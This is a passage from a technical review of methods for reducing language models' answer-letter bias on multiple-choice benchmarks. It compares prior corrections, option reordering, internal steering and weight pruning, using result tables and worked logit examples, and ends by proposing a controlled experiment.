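Prior correction nearly halves the placement range but does not make rankings steadier, probably because most benchmarks spread their correct answers fairly evenly across the letters. Rotating the options leaves about as many correct answers under each letter as before, so a letter preference hardly affects total accuracy. The rankings change because models get different individual questions right in each rotation, and prior correction removes few of those changes.

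The two kinds of method combine well because they remove different biases. A prior correction can cancel a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones, which the reversal product cannot. Applying batch calibration before the reversal product therefore lowered the placement range by another 3.7 points. Applying two prior corrections in a row added little.

### Stable answers and correct answers

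The reversal product lowered the flip rate by 15 points. Stable wrong answers rose by 6.2 points, so stable right answers rose by the remaining 8.8. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, but this gain can't be weighed directly against the rise in stable wrong answers because the two figures count different things.

Accuracy rose by less because it is measured over individual answers rather than whole questions. A four-option question that was right in three rotations and becomes right in all four adds a quarter of a question to accuracy. One that was right in one rotation and becomes wrong in all four subtracts a quarter. About two in five of the questions where the model newly settled on one wrong option did not lower accuracy, because the model had already been wrong in every rotation and had only moved between wrong options.

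Aggregation rarely introduces a new mistake. For nine in ten of the questions where the model's answer became consistent but wrong, that answer was the option it had already chosen most often across the rotations and their reverses.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. It does no harm to an evaluator who wants to know what a model believes, even when a wrong belief becomes visible in every order. But it removes a warning sign for users, since answers that change with the order are wrong more often than answers that don't. A user can keep the warning by recording whether both orders gave the same answer before combining them.

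Answers that are stable over the four rotations can also change in other orders. In part of the data that Ok and colleagues recorded in all 24 orders, the answer flipped on another balanced set of orders for 14.6% of the questions that were stable over the rotations when no correction was applied. The figure was 15.8% with PriDe and 4.6% with the reversal product.

### When bias scores disagree about a method

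Guda and colleagues compared four remedies on three small models and four tests. Their comparison is unusual because it includes both PriDe and a change to the model's weights, Bias Node Pruning. The table gives average changes in percent, relative to the unmodified models. "Variance" is how much the probability of the same content varies across option orders, and the last column is the standard deviation of accuracy across those orders. A negative number is an improvement in every column except accuracy.

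| Method | Variance | RStd | CKLD | Accuracy | Spread of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning for consistency | −58.6 | −7.6 | +92.8 | +20.0 | −27.6 |
| Order and reverse combined | −36.4 | −4.5 | +67.7 | +7.7 | +94.0 |
| Bias Node Pruning | −11.9 | 0.0 | +65.3 | +6.4 | −13.1 |
| PriDe | +188.0 | −24.0 | +43.2 | +41.9 | −4.0 |

Of the four methods, PriDe ranks first on RStd and accuracy but last on variance, so reporting only one of these scores could make it look like the best or the worst. All four methods raised CKLD on average, including Bias Node Pruning, which had lowered it in nearly all of its developers' own tests.

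Averages of relative changes can mislead, however, because one bad case can outweigh several good ones. A rise in CKLD from 0.01 to 0.05 counts as +400%, while no fall can count for more than −100%.

Phi-2's results also differ considerably from the averages. On ARC-Challenge, TeleQnA and MedMCQA, PriDe lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, and Bias Node Pruning lowered it by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Both methods raised RStd on all three tests. PriDe's large average gain in accuracy must have come from other models or the remaining test.

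The rise in variance is also suspiciously large. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, variance rose from 0.027 to 0.151. The maximum with four options is 0.1875, which a model reaches if it always gives the same option position a probability of 1 while the answer contents rotate through it. Phi-2's corrected probabilities must therefore have been close to 0 or 1. Dividing fairly even probabilities by a fixed prior should not produce this, so the result may reflect how the researchers implemented PriDe. The 41-model comparison is better evidence that PriDe fails to make individual answers consistent.

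### UniBias against calibration

In the UniBias paper, Zhou and colleagues compared their masking method with three output corrections on 12 tests. Contextual calibration uses an empty input, domain-context calibration uses random words from the task, and prototypical calibration sorts the model's output probabilities into clusters and assigns each cluster to a label. The table gives accuracy in percent on the three multiple-choice tests, with one worked example per class in the prompt. COPA, a test of cause and effect, has two options numbered 1 and 2.

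| Model and test | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 51.9 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 40.4 | 53.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 41.7 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 34.1 | 44.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, COPA | 67.6 | 67.8 | 60.4 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC-Challenge | 66.5 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 53.5 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 45.5 | 53.6 |
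| Llama 2 13B, COPA | 67.5 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, average of 12 tests | 67.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, average of 12 tests | 72.5 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

On the lettered tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, UniBias's advantage is mostly that it does not hurt accuracy. For the larger model, all three calibration methods lowered accuracy on both tests, while UniBias left it almost unchanged. For the smaller model, UniBias tied with contextual calibration on ARC-Challenge and scored about a point higher on MMLU.

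UniBias also made MMLU accuracy less dependent on the worked examples. Over five sets of examples, the 7B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.25 points without correction, 0.97 with contextual calibration and 0.24 with UniBias.

Across all 24 combinations of model and test, UniBias beat the best of the three calibration methods 14 times, tied twice and lost eight times. With both models, it lost on news topics and on two sets of film reviews. The averages also depend heavily on COPA, which has only 100 test questions but accounts for 44% of the 13B model's average gain over no correction.

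The choice of baselines favours UniBias on lettered questions. Bhatt and Ivanova found in tests on MMLU that content-free inputs are a poor guide to letter preferences, but the comparison omits PriDe and batch calibration, which avoid such inputs. UniBias also uses 20 real questions per class to choose its thresholds, while contextual calibration uses none. A fairer comparison would include a baseline that estimates a prior from those same questions. Zhou and colleagues gave prototypical calibration more data, 200 examples per class, yet it did worst on ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

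### Comparisons without a calibration baseline

Choi and colleagues did not test Bias Node Pruning against PriDe, contextual calibration or batch calibration. The most similar method they tested is DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which divides the model's final output probabilities by those it would have given at an earlier layer. They expected DoLa to reduce bias because it resembles calibration, but on ARC-Challenge it lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 52.3% to 51.1% and slightly raised its CKLD.

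Step-by-step reasoning was a stronger competitor. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by CKLD. "Pruning + option" means Bias Node Pruning with the added "I don't know" option.

| Model and test | Original | Pruning + option | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ARC-Challenge | 52.3 / 0.494 | 65.3 / 0.124 | 66.2 / 0.050 | 69.2 / 0.024 |
| Llama-3, MMLU-Redux | 41.8 / 0.589 | 48.3 / 0.288 | 50.2 / 0.124 | 50.4 / 0.095 |
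| Llama-3, CommonsenseQA | 65.4 / 0.095 | 68.1 / 0.049 | 65.3 / 0.025 | 65.9 / 0.012 |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 / 0.040 | 69.5 / 0.019 | 66.6 / 0.021 | 66.9 / 0.014 |
| Mistral, MMLU-Redux | 46.4 / 0.186 | 48.6 / 0.140 | 50.3 / 0.063 | 50.6 / 0.032 |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 63.6 / 0.042 | 66.8 / 0.016 | 63.2 / 0.025 | 64.5 / 0.021 |

With Bloomz included, reasoning alone gave a lower CKLD than pruning with the extra option in seven of nine cases, but higher accuracy in only three. Reasoning needs no access to the model's weights, so it is a natural first choice where a long reply is acceptable. Adding the other two remedies to reasoning helped further in most cases, though it is unclear how much of this improvement came from pruning.

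Adila and colleagues compared SteerFair only with the unmodified models and with inference-time intervention, another steering method. Part of their argument for SteerFair was that calibration requires several runs per question, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of options. This is roughly true of averaging over all orders of the options, but not of averaging over the rotations.

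The argument does not hold for PriDe, although the paper cites the PriDe study to support it. With a 5% sample, PriDe needs an average of only 1.45 runs per question even with ten options, and batch calibration needs one.

SteerFair also takes computation to set up. For a question with four options, it builds 16 demonstrations by combining four rotations with four fixed answers. The method worked best with 300 to 1,000 sample questions, which would mean 4,800 to 16,000 demonstrations if all had four options. PriDe would need about 150 extra runs for its 5% sample of the 1,004 four-option questions in the ScienceQA test. Storing the shared part of each prompt would reduce SteerFair's computation, but each rotation would still need a full run, so even 300 questions would need 1,200. SteerFair's advantage over PriDe, if it has one, must therefore be in its effect on the answers, and a comparison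 would have been easy to run on the same open models.

### When steering is a prior correction

Some internal interventions do exactly what a prior correction does. Let h be the model's final vector after the last normalisation step, and let w_A be the output matrix's row for the letter A. The logit of A is the dot product w_A · h. Suppose that an intervention subtracts the same vector v from h on every question:

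new logit of A = w_A · (h − v) = w_A · h − w_A · v

The last term is the same number on every question. Subtracting a constant from a logit divides that letter's probability by a constant, apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. The intervention is therefore a prior correction with

prior(A) = exp(w_A · v) / [exp(w_A · v) + exp(w_B · v) + …]

In the moons question with the extra 0.7 on A, suppose the only options are Jupiter (A) and Saturn (B). If the final vector is (2.7, 2.4), the row for A is (1, 0) and the row for B is (0, 1), the logits are 2.7 and 2.4. Subtracting v = (0.7, 0) from the final vector changes the logits to 2.0 and 2.4, which give probabilities of 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B.

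The same v corresponds to a prior of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. Dividing the original probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 by this prior and rescaling also gives 0.40 and 0.60.

Conversely, every prior over four letters has a vector v that reproduces it, as long as no letter's row is a linear combination of the other rows. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many vectors do so equally well. They differ only in their effect on other tokens, which matters if the model then writes text.

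Subtracting a fixed vector at this point has the same limits as using a fixed prior, so it would probably reduce the skew but leave most flips in place.

Choi and colleagues also treat a biased model as an unbiased one with a fixed vector b added just before the output matrix. If that were accurate, either subtracting b or dividing by the matching prior would remove the bias completely. Bias Node Pruning instead sets rows of the matrix to zero, which discards everything the corresponding numbers in the final vector carry, including information about the question.

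Suppose one of these numbers is the sum of a part from the bias and a part from the content. The bias part is 0.5 on two questions, and the content part is 0.2 on the first and −0.9 on the second, so the totals are 0.7 and −0.4. If the number affects only A's logit, with a weight of 1, subtracting the bias lowers that logit by 0.5 on both questions. Zeroing the row lowers it by 0.7 on the first question and raises it by 0.4 on the second.

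### What normalisation and later layers change

The equivalence is exact only if the intervention subtracts v after the final normalisation. Most current models divide the final vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared entries) before applying the output matrix. If the intervention subtracts v before this step, its effect depends on the final vector's length.

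Suppose two questions have the vectors (4, 3) and (8, 6) before normalisation, and the rows for A and B are unchanged. Dividing by the root mean square turns both vectors into (1.13, 0.85), so the model gives identical probabilities and answers A both times. The table shows the effect of subtracting v at each point.

| Intervention | Logits for (4, 3) | Logits for (8, 6) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
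| None | 1.13, 0.85 | 1.13, 0.85 | A, A |
| Subtract (0.4, 0) after normalisation | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.73, 0.85 | B, B |
| Subtract (1.5, 0) before normalisation | 0.91, 1.09 | 1.04, 0.96 | B, A |

No prior correction could produce the last row, because it would have to adjust two identical sets of probabilities differently. If the vectors before normalisation have similar lengths on most questions and v is much shorter than they are, the result will differ only slightly from that of a prior correction.

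Steering at an earlier layer can differ much more from a prior correction. Suppose that a later feed-forward unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and that this output is added to A's logit. If an intervention lowers x by 1, A's logit falls by 1 where x was 3, by 0.4 where x was 0.4, and not at all where x was −2.

SteerFair's final step adds another source of variation because it rescales each head's output to its original length. In the earlier example, subtracting (1, 1) from (3, 4) and rescaling lowered the first number by 0.23. Doing the same to (4, 3) gives (4.16, 2.77), which raises the first number by 0.16. Subtracting one fixed vector can therefore raise a number on one question and lower the same number on another.

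Although UniBias intervenes inside the model, its effect is close to that of prior correction because it masks a component only if the component adds nearly the same amount on every question. For example, if a feed-forward vector raises A's logit by 0.35 per unit and its coefficient stays between 1.9 and 2.1, masking it directly lowers A's logit by 0.67 to 0.74. A prior correction of 0.7 would have almost the same effect. Any further difference comes from later layers that respond to the missing contribution.

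To remove a preference that varies between questions, an intervention must also vary between them. But a shift that varies for reasons unrelated to the preference adds new errors. Telling these cases apart requires a test that counts flips.

### Cost and access

The table compares what each method requires for four-option questions. "Set-up" covers runs made before the test or in addition to it.

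| Method | Access | Correct answers | Set-up | Runs per question | Settings to tune | Effect on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Letter probabilities | None | None | 1 | None in the basic version | None |
| PriDe | Letter probabilities | None | 3 extra runs per sampled question | 1 | Sample size | None |
| Reversal product | Letter probabilities | None | None | 2 | None | None |
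| Average over rotations | Letter probabilities, or answers for a vote | None | None | 4 | None | None |
| UniBias | Activations | 20 per class, or about 40 unlabelled | One pass over the sample per distinct mask | 1 | Thresholds for heads and feed-forward vectors | No test on free text |
| SteerFair | Activations | Only for tuning | 16 demonstrations per sampled question | 1 | Strength and number of heads | No test on free text |
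| Bias Node Pruning | Weights | 32 questions | 24 runs per sampled question | 1 | Number of rows | Worse summaries |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Weights | None | Training on up to 24 orders per question | 1 | Weight of the entropy term, training settings | User can remove it |

UniBias takes less work to set up than its many threshold combinations suggest, because most of them select the same components. On one set of film reviews, 80 combinations for the feed-forward vectors produced only four different masks to try. Bias Node Pruning can take more work than it appears to, because it can use only questions that the model answers correctly in half to two-thirds of the orders of the answer options. A tester may have to screen many more than 32 questions to find 32 that qualify.

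The delay from averaging can also be shorter than you would expect from the number of runs. Guda and colleagues cut the time by 84% to 95% by storing the shared question and processing its reorderings together. If their baseline was 24 separate runs, averaging took about as long as one to four runs.

Changing the weights can affect the model's other work, unlike output methods, which act only when an answer letter is read. Choi and colleagues tested Llama-3 on two other tasks after setting 32 rows to zero, the number they used in their main tests. Accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 22.0% to 20.6%. On news summaries, a score for words shared with a reference summary fell from 20.4 to 16.6. They describe the decline as slight, but the summary score fell by nearly a fifth. Setting only eight rows to zero caused almost no loss.

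When letter probabilities are available, the evidence favours correcting the output before trying internal methods. Batch calibration needs no extra model runs and evens out how often the model picks each letter when the answer key is balanced. A second run with the options in reverse order removes many flips. An internal method would have to reduce flips in a single run to justify its extra demands.

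### The missing experiment

None of the five papers compared here tests whether an internal method can do that better than a prior correction. Ok and colleagues did not test any internal interventions. The papers on UniBias, Bias Node Pruning and SteerFair do not test PriDe or batch calibration, and Guda and colleagues do not report skew.

The experiment would test every method in the table above on the same questions and the same open models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more. The questions should be hard enough that accuracy stays below 75% with four options, since higher accuracy limits how many answers can flip. Each method would use the same 5% of questions for set-up and the same small labelled set for tuning. With each method applied, the models would then answer the remaining questions in all four rotations, and the researchers would report accuracy, flip rate, skew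 and the share of stable wrong answers.

Three controls would make the results easier to interpret:

1. A vector subtracted after the final normalisation, chosen to match PriDe's prior. It must give exactly PriDe's answers, so any difference reveals a programming error.
2. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, and random masks of the same size as UniBias's, to show how much comes from disturbing the model at all.
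3. A prior with its values assigned to the wrong letters, to do the same for the output methods.

The researchers should also record how much each internal method shifts each letter's logit, relative to the other letters, on every question. If the shifts hardly vary between questions, the method amounts to a prior correction, and correcting the prior directly would work as well and needs less compute. If the shifts do vary, a fall in the flip rate means the method has removed bias that no fixed prior can correct, while an unchanged flip rate means the variation has brought no benefit.

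The sample has to be large enough to detect modest differences. Suppose two methods disagree on whether a question flips in 10% of cases. The standard error of the difference between their flip rates is then about one percentage point with 1,000 questions and about 0.3 with 10,000. The full MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, would be large enough to detect a one-point difference, but ARC-Challenge alone would not.
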